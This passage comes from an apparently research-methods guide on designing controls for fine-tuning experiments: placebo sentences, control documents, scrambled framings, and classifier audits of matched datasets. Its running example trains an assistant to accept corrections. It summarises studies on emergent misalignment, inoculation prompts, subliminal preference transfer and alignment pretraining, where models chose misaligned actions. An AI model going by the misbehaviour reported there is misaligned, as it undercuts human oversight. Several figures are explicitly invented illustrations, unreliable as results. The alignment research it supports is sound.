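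Suppose the framed copy accepts 82% of corrections, and copies trained with placebo sentences accept 72% (baking), 69% (gardening), 71% (astronomy), 77% (tailoring) and 70% (football). The placebo average is 71.8%, about 10 points below the framed copy. With only one placebo, the reported gap could range from 5 points (tailoring) to 13 (gardening).

With a limited number of training runs, it is better to try more placebos than to repeat the same one. Let $\sigma_p$ be the standard deviation of the acceptance rate between placebo subjects and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between training runs. If these sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average over $m$ runs is

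$$\frac{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_r^2}{m}\ \text{ with } m \text{ different placebos,}\qquad \sigma_p^2+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{m}\ \text{ with one placebo run } m \text{ times.}$$

If both standard deviations are 3 points and $m$ is 5, the standard error is 1.9 points with five placebos and 3.3 with one. Repeating a single placebo never shows whether it is typical, but a few repeats are still useful for estimating $\sigma_r$.

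The researcher should also test each candidate on the original model before any training. In the ship experiment, the researcher would ask the test questions with the placebo text in the context and check whether the model still accepts about 60% of corrections. If the model gives 400 answers with the text and 400 without it, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, which is too large to detect a 3-point shift. With 4,000 answers of each kind, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

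A placebo that passes this test may still have an effect in training. None of the four sentences that later worked like the Iceland sentence produced a misaligned answer before training. The researcher therefore needs to test the placebo copies under several prompts too, as in the previous section's grid. Riché and Warncke suggest using three system prompts, one for training the baseline, one for training with the intervention and one for testing, so that both models are tested under a prompt they weren't trained with.

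Whether a text is irrelevant also depends on the behaviour and on what the model has already learned. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced misalignment from ordinary insecure code, but Tan and colleagues found it much less effective when the misalignment depended on a trigger. They also trained GPT-4.1 on number sequences from a model told to love owls. Training on such sequences can pass on that preference. A prompt about hating owls prevented this, but one about loving birds did not. Sharing one important word with the framing may therefore be enough to make a placebo active. The effect of "You are Alice." on Qwen also changed once earlier training had taught the model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt then worked as an inoculation, and the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob.

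Small changes in wording can matter this much, so the researcher should settle on the placebo texts and the pass mark for the first test before training, then report the result for every placebo. Dropping the tailoring placebo afterwards because 77% looked odd would raise the average gap from about 10 points to 11.5.

### Control documents

Some researchers train models on articles and stories instead of conversations. The placebo is then a set of control documents, which raises the same questions about length, subject and style.

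In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether text about AI affects a model's behavior. One model's training data included an extra 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic (model-written) documents about AI systems that behave well. Another's included the same amount about AI systems that behave badly, and the baseline had no added documents. The researchers then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in a range of scenarios.

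On questions that had corresponding synthetic documents, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 9% with the aligned documents and 51% with the misaligned ones. The 42-point difference between the last two is good evidence that the content of the documents matters, because the sets match in size and cover similar scenarios. Comparisons with the baseline are weaker evidence because adding any synthetic text might itself change the rate.

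Suppose that any 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic text about such scenarios would lower the rate by 10 points. The aligned content would then account for a drop of 26 points instead of 36, and the misaligned content would account for a rise of 16 points instead of 6. The difference would still be 42 points, but the effect of the misaligned documents, though still smaller, would be much closer in size to that of the aligned ones.

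A control set could also help explain the strange result that, after the same further training, the model that had seen the misaligned documents was less misaligned than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. A general benefit from the extra synthetic text could produce the same result. Leaving out another condition is understandable, since each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

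*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of tokens. Midtraining is further training on documents, usually before the model learns to follow instructions. The paper's models assigned trading ships to routes in a fictional world. Some trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. A control model trained on unrelated documents from Dolmino, an existing pretraining mixture.

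All the models then learned the task from examples where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after the charter documents and chose profit 92% of the time after the profit documents. Since both sets describe the same world, this comparison isolates the effect of the motive fairly well.

The control documents match the charter documents in size but not in subject or style, though they are still useful. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the control model followed those five as well as the charter model did, so the charter documents weren't needed for them. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air scored 19% with the control documents and 53% with the charter documents. Some of that difference could come from familiarity with the fictional world. A set of documents about that world that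 omitted the two rules would help measure how much.

The researchers also replaced the charter documents' demonstrations of those two rules with the same number of tokens of description, and the benefit of midtraining shrank. If they had only deleted the demonstrations, the drop could have come from having less training text. The descriptions may have partly taught the rules, so the experiment could understate how much the demonstrations mattered.

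In one experiment, Baines and colleagues midtrained a Gemma base model on 190 million tokens for the charter and only 50 million for the control, then added the resulting parameter changes to a version that already followed instructions. After supervised fine-tuning, the charter model followed the charter 34 points more often than the control, and some of that gap could come from the larger amount of midtraining. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was only 8 points. Both comparisons start from the same two midtrained models, so the unequal token counts are less likely to explain the drop from 34 to 8.

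For a ship framing delivered through documents, the closest control would use the same generating models, document types and token count, but describe in plain language the same assistants accepting the same corrections. The researcher could add a set about ships without captains or orders, and another of ordinary web text. If the budget covers only one control, the plain-language set is the best choice because it changes the least besides the framing.

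## Adding a scrambled framing

The ship placebo in the previous section mentions neither captains nor orders, so it can't separate the effect of the metaphor's meaning from the effect of words like "captain". A scrambled framing is better suited to this because it uses the framing's own words or passages, rearranged or reassigned so that they no longer frame the advice. If a copy of the model trained on the scrambled version accepts as many corrections as the framed copy, the vocabulary alone may produce the effect.

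In the invented results, the copy trained with ship sentences accepted 75% of corrections and the framed copy 82%. Suppose a scrambled copy accepts 77%. About 2 of the remaining 7 points would come from the metaphor's vocabulary and 5 from its meaning. This split assumes that scrambling changed nothing else, which is the hardest part to ensure.

The advice has to stay intact, so only the framing should be scrambled. The original ship answer makes this awkward, because "steer by them" is both metaphor and advice. It is easier to put the metaphor in a separate passage before the plain answer about the customer records:

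> A helmsman turns the wheel at once whenever the captain changes the course. The captain answers for the ship and may know of rocks that the helmsman cannot see.

### Five ways to scramble the passage

Shuffling the words turns the first sentence into "Course the at helmsman changes wheel a captain once the whenever turns the." The shuffled version keeps every word but no longer describes anyone giving or following an order.

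Shuffling the sentences has very little effect here because each of the two sentences makes its point without the other. It works better on framings that depend on a sequence of events. For example, "The helmsman ignored the captain. The ship struck a rock" suggests that disobedience caused the wreck, but reversing the two sentences removes that suggestion.

A passage swap replaces the passage in the customer-records answer with one from another answer in the set. The new passage might come from an answer about admitting a mistake in an invoice: "A lookout who misreads a light tells the captain before the ship reaches the shoal." The customer-records answer still has a well-written passage about a ship, but the passage no longer illustrates stopping work when told to.

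Replacing content words with others of the same part of speech might give "A harbour hauls the rope at once whenever the anchor paints the deck." The grammar and function words such as "the" and "whenever" stay the same.

Finally, the researcher can move the original passage to the end of the answer, so the model learns the advice without the captain in the preceding text. This tests whether the metaphor has to come first. The researcher learns little about the effect of vocabulary, because the metaphor is intact.

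| Version | Token count | Word frequencies | Grammar | Fluency | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | Roughly kept | Kept in each answer | Lost | Lost | Who does what to whom |
| Shuffled sentences | Kept | Kept in each answer | Kept | Mostly kept | The order of events or reasons |
| Swapped passages | Kept across the set | Kept across the set | Kept | Kept within each passage | The fit between framing and advice |
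| Replaced content words | Roughly kept | Kept for function words | Mostly kept | Partly kept | The framing's claims and its original content words |
| Framing moved to the end | Kept | Kept in each answer | Kept | Kept | The framing's position before the advice |

The token counts for shuffled and replaced words are only approximate, so the researcher should count again after scrambling.

### Why shuffled words make a poor control

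Word shuffling is the easiest method and the most misleading. The original model assigns very low probability to shuffled text, so shuffling changes the training as well as the meaning.

An earlier section imagined a reply with 100 advice tokens at an average loss of 1 and 40 framing tokens at an average loss of 3, so that the framing accounted for 55% of the loss. If shuffling raises the framing's average loss to 7, its share becomes 280 out of 380, or 74%. The share of the training signal rises less steeply than this. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss $\ell$ and its gradient with respect to $z$, the model's raw score for that token, are

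$$\ell=-\ln p,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z}=-(1-p)$$

When $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the loss rises tenfold, from 0.7 to 6.9, but the gradient's size only doubles, from 0.5 to almost 1. The larger problem is that the gradient stays large for shuffled passages. A model soon gets better at predicting fluent ship passages, but it can't learn to predict a random order except by memorising each example. The shuffled passages therefore keep adding noise to training while the model learns the advice.

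If the scrambled copy accepts fewer corrections than the framed copy, the reason could be that scrambling removed the metaphor's meaning, or that the scrambled copy learned the advice less well.

The model may also learn to write disordered text. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic school mathematics problems with written working that a program could check step by step. With 10% shuffling in the working, the models still answered 99.9% of problems correctly at the difficulty they had trained on, but none of the working they wrote passed the check. Disordered text would cause problems in a framed-answer experiment even if the advice was still intact, because a judge may mark a jumbled reply as a refusal and a coherence filter may discard it.

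The same experiment shows that a light shuffle can be too weak to reveal that token order matters. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, models scored 58% after training on correct working, 60% with 10% shuffling and 28% with 30% shuffling. These models had no earlier training on ordinary language, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to fine-tuning.

Before training anything, the researcher should run the original model over every condition and record the average loss on the framing and on the advice separately. Suppose the framing passages average 3.0 in the framed set, 3.2 after passage swaps, 5.1 after word replacement and 7.0 after shuffling. The passage swap is then the best match, and if the shuffled copy behaves differently from the framed one, the difference is hard to interpret. Putting the scrambled text in the user's turn would keep it out of the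 loss, but it could still make the reply harder to predict. (Masking random tokens, which comes up under attribution, raises a related question about how much text to remove.)

### What earlier shuffling studies found

Much of what researchers know about scrambled text comes from older work on whether language models learn grammar. That work concerns different kinds of models, but it shows how much information can remain in a text after shuffling.

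One such study briefly trained language models on sentences with a particular structure, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers." This improved the models' predictions for new sentences of the same type more than for other types, which the researchers took as evidence that the models represented syntax. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the procedure after scrambling the words of each training sentence but not the test sentences. The advantage for sentences of the same type shrank but was still statistically significant for six of the seven types.

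Kodner and Gupta suspected that the words themselves were partly responsible. Every sentence had to make sense, so sentences of one type tended to use related words, even though the training and test sentences shared few words. They also pointed out that the original study had no standard for how large an effect should be, so a model trained on scrambled sentences could pass the same test. A framing experiment has this weakness if it only reports that the framed copy differs significantly from the neutral copy. It also needs to compare the framed copy with the scrambled one and report the size of the difference.

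Shuffling text in larger pieces destroys less information. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) measured how much preceding text helps a model predict what follows. Shuffling single words removed 41% of the usable information from text at a middle distance and 84% from distant text. Shuffling groups of three words removed 31% and 50%, which means that short runs of words carried much of the information. "The captain changes" would survive as a group of three, and a reader could still work out who was in charge.

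*Shuffled OPSD* (2026), a study of models that learn from their own outputs, uses a graded set of controls that would suit the ship experiment. Some conditions shuffle blocks of words, and the block size determines how much local order survives. Another pools the words of all the training problems and redistributes them at random, keeping each problem's word count. Doing this with the ship passages would preserve the set's total vocabulary but remove each passage's own selection of words. However, the result would be at least as improbable as an ordinary shuffle.

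Even a complete shuffle may not remove all information about word order. Models pretrained on sentences with shuffled words performed almost as well as ordinary ones on a popular set of language tests. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal representations of two words, which came first in the intact sentence. It was right 80% of the time for the ordinary model, 72% for the model pretrained on shuffled text, and 50%, or chance, for a model with no information about position.

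They found three sources for the leak:

- The software had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed next to each other in the right order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter.
- Short sentences often kept some of their original neighbours by chance.
- Different words tend to appear in sentences of different lengths, so a word's frequency and the length of its sentence together carried some information about order.

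The second leak arises because some neighbouring words stay together when a sentence is shuffled. In a random shuffle of $n$ different words, each neighbouring pair stays together in the same order with probability $1/n$. There are $n-1$ pairs, so the expected number that survive is $(n-1)/n$, or just under one, whatever the length. On average, one pair in 13 survives in a 13-word sentence, compared with one in four in a four-word sentence. Short ship phrases such as "Obey the captain" are therefore especially hard to scramble.

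Shuffling tokens instead of words would stop the first leak, but it might also split words like "helmsman". The control is meant to keep the ship vocabulary, so shuffling whole words is better, even though some order remains. The shuffled models fell further behind on harder tests that depended on word order, so it also helps to measure more than one kind of behaviour.

### Replacing content words

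Part-of-speech substitution avoids the worst of the disorder that shuffling causes. The most careful recent example comes from brain imaging. In *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026) used text descriptions of photographs to predict the brain activity of two people who had viewed the photographs. They measured how much adding a vision model to the text improved the predictions, and compared the improvement for written captions and spoken narratives.

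To test whether the difference depended on the content of each picture's description, they replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and numerals with other words from the same dataset. For example, "A black dog runs under a blue sky" becomes "A silver table jumps under a green sea." The new sentence has the same length, function words and order of parts of speech.

After the replacement, a difference between captions and narratives remained in brain regions that respond to faces and bodies, so the original content words can't fully explain it. In regions that respond to places, the difference reversed. But the replacement also made the text a much worse predictor. For one participant's place regions, the correlation between predicted and measured activity fell from 0.61 to 0.20 with four captions. Nadolskis and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scrambled result as a separate measure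 of "form". The scramble also preserves some informative features. Even a count of determiners, words such as "a" and "the", weakly predicted activity in the place regions.

They also checked whether the text processing itself affected the results. Their software split each description into words, replaced some of them and rejoined the text, which could have altered spacing or punctuation. When they ran the original descriptions through the same steps without replacing anything, the measured contribution of vision changed by at most 0.00012. In a fine-tuning experiment, the model could learn from stray spaces around apostrophes if they appeared in only one set. Putting both the framed and neutral sets through the same split-and-rejoin step removes this difference, even if the step alters spacing or punctuation.

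The ship experiment needs a different rule for choosing replacement words. Nadolskis and colleagues excluded every content word in the original description from its replacements. If every ship passage contains "captain", that rule would remove "captain" from the entire scrambled set, and the control would no longer test the metaphor's vocabulary. The ship experiment can avoid this by letting the word return in a different role, as in "A harbour hauls the captain". Random sampling can also change how often words appear. In the brain study, words for people occurred in 44% of the original four-caption texts and 70% of the scrambled ones.

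### Swapping passages between answers

A passage swap keeps every sentence fluent, so it largely avoids the problem of improbable text. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, used this kind of swap to test whether a small programming model could learn from descriptions of errors. He trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model, on 1,964 examples each. Each example combined a programming task and failed code with information about the error. For the mismatched adapter, İşcan reassigned the error information so that none of it stayed with its own task.

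Training loss started at 0.54 for the true pairing and 0.49 for the mismatched one, so the swap did not make the text harder to predict. İşcan then gave each version of the model four attempts at each of 40 difficult tasks and counted a task as solved if any attempt passed the public tests.

| Version | Tasks solved out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Adapter with mismatched errors | 10 |
| Adapter with true errors | 8 |
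| No adapter | 8 |

The true error information gave no visible benefit, but the experiment was very small. The adapters differed on only four tasks, of which the true adapter solved one and the mismatched adapter solved three. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the mismatched adapter would occur 31% of the time. İşcan had planned the study to detect a lead of at least four tasks, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. He did not test whether the adapters were equivalent, and the result doesn't establish that they are. In a separate experiment that put the error information in the prompt, the true information did better. The model solved 10 tasks when shown its own errors and 8 when shown errors from other tasks. Both differences look like chance.

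Two of İşcan's checks are worth copying. İşcan switched the adapter off and got exactly the original model's output, which rules out the adapter never having loaded. A pilot run also showed that one control prompt had lost the programming task along with the error information, so any comparison with that prompt would have made the error information look more useful than it was. Reading a few scrambled answers in full would catch the same mistake in the ship set.

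Average accuracy can conceal larger effects of mismatching on harder problems. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, using records of a search algorithm's steps. Models trained on records from the wrong mazes did about as well as those trained on the right ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. But when Puduppully and colleagues swapped the working between mathematics problems, their models solved 82% of problems at the training difficulty, against 100% with the correct working. They solved almost all the problems with up to four operations but only 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems they scored about 17%, barely above the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. Swapping only between problems with equal numbers of operations gave almost the same results, so mismatched length was not the cause.

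The ship experiment should therefore include difficult corrections, such as ones the assistant has good reason to think are mistaken. A swap might make no difference when the operator asks for something trivial but matter a great deal when the correction is difficult.

The swap also has to give each answer a passage that doesn't fit it. "The captain changes the course" suits almost any answer about stopping a task, so exchanging passages between two such answers would still leave each with a passage that fits. It is better to swap passages of similar token length between answers that give different kinds of advice. A reader can then see each answer with its original passage and a swapped one, in random order, and choose the better fit. If the reader picks the original only about half the time, the swap has failed.

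Even a successful swap preserves the framing's general theme of obedience, because nearly every passage still describes a crew that defers to its captain. If the swapped copy accepts 81% of corrections and the framed copy 82%, matching each metaphor to its advice makes little difference, but the theme may still be responsible for the whole effect.

Swapping who obeys whom while keeping the same words would test that theme directly. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this method to study how a judge model's preferences pass to a model trained on its scores. One judge's prompt contains "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." and the other's contains "You dislike sloths. You like lemurs." The prompts have exactly the same words and are equally fluent. The equivalent sentence for the ship framing is "A captain changes the course at once whenever the helmsman turns the wheel."

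This sentence frames the advice in the opposite direction, so it may lower acceptance. If the reversed copy accepts 66% and the neutral copy 70%, the 16-point gap between the framed and reversed copies combines a 12-point rise from the framing and a 4-point fall from the reversal. A researcher who wants a control with no hierarchy can write a fluent sentence around the same nouns, such as "The captain and the helmsman both know the wheel and the course." This keeps the important words, though not all of them.

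## Checking whether the two sets can still be told apart

Matching addresses only the differences a researcher has thought of. An audit of the finished sets can find others, and it takes much less compute than fine-tuning a model on data that turns out to be poorly matched. The researcher first compares simple features of the two sets, then trains a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) to predict which set each text came from.

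### Comparing simple features

A short script can measure the following features in all 890 pairs:

| Feature | What to measure | How the ship answers might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens and sentences per answer | The metaphor adds a clause |
| Punctuation | Commas, dashes and semicolons per 100 words | Comparisons need extra commas |
| Lists | Share of answers with bullets or numbered steps | Plain answers drift into numbered steps |
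| Sentence length | Average and spread | Comparisons make sentences longer |
| Opening words | Frequency of each first word | More answers start with "As" |
| Word frequencies | Rate of every word, including "the" and "of" | "The captain" and "the wheel" add articles |
| Hedging | Rate of "may", "might" and "perhaps" | A captain's orders leave less room for doubt |
| Readability | A formula that combines word and sentence length | "Rocks" is shorter than "problems" |

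Opening words and common words are easy to overlook. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which language model had written a reply. Given only the reply's first token, the classifiers identified the model correctly about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the four other chat models in the study.

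For each feature, the researcher subtracts the neutral answer's value from the framed answer's and averages the differences across pairs. The size of the average matters more than its statistical significance. Suppose the framed sentences are 0.4 words longer on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 4 words. With 890 pairs, that average is three standard errors from zero but only a tenth of a standard deviation. With twenty features, about one will pass a 5% significance test by chance.

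Two sets can match on every feature separately and still differ in how the features combine. In *The Classification Permutation Test*, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov (2016) re-examined a study that compared bombed villages in Chechnya with matched villages. The two groups looked almost perfectly balanced on each characteristic, but a classifier using all the characteristics together could tell them apart better than chance. In the ship experiment, both sets might have the same spread of lengths and the same number of answers that open with a command, but the commands might open the long answers in one set and the short answers in the other.

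### Training a classifier on the pairs

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a general way to test whether two collections of examples come from the same distribution. For the ship experiment, the steps are:

1. Label every framed answer 1 and every neutral answer 0.
2. Shuffle the pairs and hold out 100 of them, which gives 200 texts for the test.
3. Train the classifier on the other 790 pairs.
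4. Have it label the held-out texts, and record its accuracy, the share it labels correctly.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the sets don't differ, the accuracy $\hat t$ on $n$ held-out texts approximately follows a normal distribution:

$$\hat t\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\frac12,\ \frac{1}{4n}\right)$$

With 200 texts, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried the method on research papers, with 138 to 394 held out for each comparison. A small neural network detected the difference between papers on different topics every time, and wrongly detected one in 0.2% of trials with papers on the same topic.

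The classifier also gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be framed. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen framed answer scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, which is 0.5 if the classifier is guessing. If two framed answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two neutral ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the framed answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

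AUROC can reveal a difference that accuracy misses. If a classifier scores every framed answer 0.48 and every neutral one 0.43, it labels them all neutral at a cutoff of 0.5, so its accuracy is 50%, but its AUROC is 1. Counting how many framed answers score higher than their neutral partners also helps. Both answers in a pair address the same question, so differences in topic can't affect the comparison.

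Both members of a pair have to stay on the same side of the train-test split, because separating them can hide a real difference between the sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a classifier that used a language model's internal states to distinguish two versions of the same examples. A random split often put one version in the training data and the other, nearly identical but with the opposite label, in the test data. Accuracy was 24.4%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when the pairs stayed together. In the ship experiment, a classifier trained on the neutral answer about customer records may label its framed partner neutral too, because most of the words are the same.

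A logistic regression on word frequencies is a good first classifier because it gives each word a readable weight. A fine-tuned language model is more sensitive. On replies without punctuation or other special characters, Sun and colleagues reached 85.5% accuracy with a logistic regression on words and word pairs, and 95.1% with a fine-tuned model. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov suggest running two standard classifiers by default and reporting both results, so that researchers can't choose the more convenient one.

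### Hiding the framing from the classifier

Any reasonable classifier will score close to 100% on complete answers, because the researcher deliberately used "captain" in one set and "operator" in the other. That score doesn't show whether the sets also differ in length, format or style, so the audit needs runs in which the classifier can't rely on the framing.

The most direct approach is to remove the framing passages, along with any filler in the neutral answers. This is simple when each metaphor is in its own passage before the advice. When the metaphor runs through the answer, as in "steer by them", the researcher can replace the metaphorical phrase and its literal counterpart with the same marker, and replace both "captain" and "operator" with "PERSON". Cutting text from only one set would leave shorter answers or odd gaps that the classifier could use to tell the sets apart.

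If the researcher made the framed set by adding passages to finished plain answers, the remaining text is identical in both sets, and this run only checks the code. The run is much more informative when a model wrote the two versions separately, because the instruction to use a ship metaphor may also have changed how the model phrased the literal advice.

Another approach is to keep only features that carry little meaning. *POSNoise* (2020) does this for authorship analysis by replacing topic words with their parts of speech and keeping function words and punctuation. The first sentence of the ship answer would become roughly "VERB the NOUN and VERB ADVERB to the ADJECTIVE NOUN, as a NOUN VERB the NOUN when the NOUN VERB NOUN." The method works best with simple classifiers. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) didn't use it with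 neural classifiers because those classifiers rely on the meanings of the words it removes.

Masking the topic words doesn't hide the metaphor completely, because similes need words like "as" and "like", and the masked sentence still contains the comparison "as a NOUN VERB the NOUN". Comparing the framed set with the ship placebo helps, because both have extra text about ships. On complete answers the classifier could still use "captain" to tell the sets apart, so this comparison should also use masked text.

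Suppose the runs give these invented results:

| Sets compared | Text the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Framed and neutral | Complete answers | 99% |
| Framed and neutral | Answers with the framing removed | 58% |
| Framed and neutral | Topic words masked | 71% |
| Framed and ship placebo | Topic words masked | 60% |
| Neutral and a second neutral set | Complete answers | 51% |

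The researcher should expect the 99%. The drop from 71% to 60% suggests that much of the difference in function words and punctuation comes from the extra text about ships rather than from the comparison with a captain's orders. The last row checks the audit itself. The same model wrote both neutral sets from the same instructions, so a score well above 50% would point to an error, such as different line endings in the two files. Sun and colleagues found that replies from a single model were hard to separate even when the sampling method differed, with accuracies between 50.0% and 59.6%.

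### What 58% of 200 texts means

The row with the framing removed needs the closest attention, because it should be near 50%. An accuracy of 58% means that the classifier labelled 116 of the 200 texts correctly. Wilson's formula gives a confidence interval for an accuracy $a$ on $n$ texts:

$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(a+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right)$$

With $a=0.58$, $n=200$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 51% to 65%. Guessing would get 116 or more of the 200 right only about 1.4% of the time, so the remaining text probably reveals which set it came from. However, the true accuracy could be anywhere from barely above chance to nearly two in three.

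This calculation treats the 200 texts as independent, but they are 100 pairs. *A new non-parametric test for multivariate paired data* (2020) warns that ordinary two-sample tests are generally unsuitable for paired data for this reason. It is safer to analyze the pairs. If the sets don't differ, swapping the labels within a pair shouldn't matter. A swap turns two correct guesses into two wrong ones but leaves a pair with one of each unchanged, so only pairs with two correct or two wrong guesses carry any evidence.

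The same 58% can hide very different results:

- The classifier gets both texts right in 58 pairs and both wrong in 42. A split at least this favourable would happen by chance about 6.7% of the time, so the evidence is weak.
- It gets both right in 16 pairs, one right in 84, and both wrong in none. The probability of this by chance is 1 in 65,536.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov encountered a similar problem with matched students at two-year and four-year colleges. When they shuffled the labels among all the students, the two-year and four-year students looked more alike than random assignment would have made them, but when they shuffled only within matched groups, the classifier told them apart better than chance. The shuffling has to follow the way the researcher built the data, which for the ship experiment means swapping labels within pairs.

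The pattern with 16 pairs would appear if 16 of the 100 framed answers contained something that never occurs in the neutral ones, such as a closing sentence that begins "In short". The classifier would label those 16 framed and everything else neutral, getting 116 of the 200 texts right. A faint difference in every answer could produce the same accuracy but would be harder to fix.

To find out which is more likely, the researcher can read the texts that the classifier labelled correctly with the most confidence, then look at the words with the largest weights in the logistic regression. The researcher can easily remove a stock closing sentence by regenerating both versions of the affected answers. The next test should use pairs that weren't used to find the problem, because repeated repairs against the same 100 pairs could lower the score on those pairs without making the full sets more alike.

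No published threshold separates a harmless score from a harmful one. An accuracy of 58% measures how easily a classifier can separate the texts, but not how much the difference would affect a fine-tuned model.

### What a chance-level score leaves open

Even if the classifier scores 50%, the sets may differ in ways that it can't detect. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov simulated two groups with the same distribution for each of three features but different correlations between the features. A logistic regression on the separate features could not distinguish the groups, but it could once they added combinations of features. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, could also distinguish them.

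The number of held-out texts limits the test too. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, Lopez-Paz and Oquab approximate the probability of detecting a difference at the 5% level as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt n-0.82}{\sqrt{\frac14-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 200 texts, the test would detect a true accuracy of 58% about 73% of the time, but a true accuracy of 53% only 21% of the time. The researcher can do better with cross-validation, which trains several classifiers so that every pair is held out once. With all 1,780 texts in the test, the probability of detecting 53% rises to about 81%. These figures ignore the pairing, so they are only a rough guide.

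In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, classifiers kept improving until they had about 10,000 training examples, far more than the ship experiment has. Stronger pretrained models also did better on the same replies. Older ones such as BERT reached about 91% accuracy, and the newest reached 97.1%. A weak classifier trained on 790 pairs could miss a pattern that a larger one would find.

A test designed for a particular feature can be more sensitive than a classifier. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, proved that, for normally distributed data and a linear classifier, testing by classifier accuracy is close to the best possible method but may lose a constant factor of statistical power. They advise caution when data are scarce. If the researcher suspects that the framed answers use more dashes, counting dashes is the better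 test.

Software errors can also produce a score near chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports an AUROC of 0.534 for a classifier on a Mistral model. The software had added the start-of-text marker twice, and the score changed after the researchers corrected this. A simple precaution is to plant a known difference, for example by replacing commas with dashes in a fifth of the framed answers, and check that the classifier finds it. If it doesn't, a score of 50% on the real data is little evidence that the two sets can't be told apart.

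### How well signatures survive rewriting

A stylistic signature is a pattern in wording or layout that reveals which model or process produced a text. Research on identifying a text's source shows that such patterns are hard to remove.

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a reply, using 10,000 replies from each model for training and the rest for testing. To find which features of the replies identified the model, they altered the replies in several ways, including having GPT-4o mini rewrite them, and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

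| Version of the replies | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and other special characters removed | 95.1% |
| Words shuffled as well | 88.9% |
| Letters shuffled instead of words | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all other text replaced | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

The high score after shuffling shows that word choice alone is enough to identify the source of most replies. Asking for plain text or a short paragraph also made little difference. In a similar test with four smaller models, accuracy was 96.3% without special instructions, 93.0% with a 100-word limit and 91.4% with formatting forbidden.

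The scores after paraphrasing and translation probably reflect content as well as style, because the five models were free to make different points and a paraphrase keeps those points. The 91.4% is therefore likely to overstate how much style alone survives a paraphrase. Two sets written from the same list of points would lose some of the signal that comes from content.

In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier on word frequencies to identify which of seven models had written passages about financial risk (chance was 14.3%), then tested it on rewritten passages. Its accuracy fell sharply after some rewrites, which at first seems to contradict these results, but a classifier that used character sequences and had also trained on rewritten passages was almost perfect.

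| Rewrite | Word classifier trained on originals only | Character classifier also trained on rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | Not reported |
| Translation to another language and back | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Paraphrase | 53.1% | 99.8% |
| Style transfer to the register of company filings | 29.0% | 99.3% |
| Rewrite intended to disguise the source | 46.9% | 99.6% |

The character classifier also did badly when it trained only on originals (51.0% after paraphrasing and 49.0% after style transfer), so the difference comes from the training data rather than the type of feature. Rewriting had changed the signatures without erasing them. This also explains most of the apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, who always retrained on the altered text. An audit should therefore train the classifier on the final version of both sets, because one trained on earlier drafts could score close to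 chance even when clear signatures remain.

Armstrong also tested whether rewriting made generated text harder to distinguish from human text. The AUROC stayed above 0.9999 after every rewrite. But the generated texts were summaries and the human ones were paragraphs from company filings, so some of the separation may come from the difference in task. Model-written and human-written answers to the same questions may be harder to tell apart.

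### Rewriting one set or both

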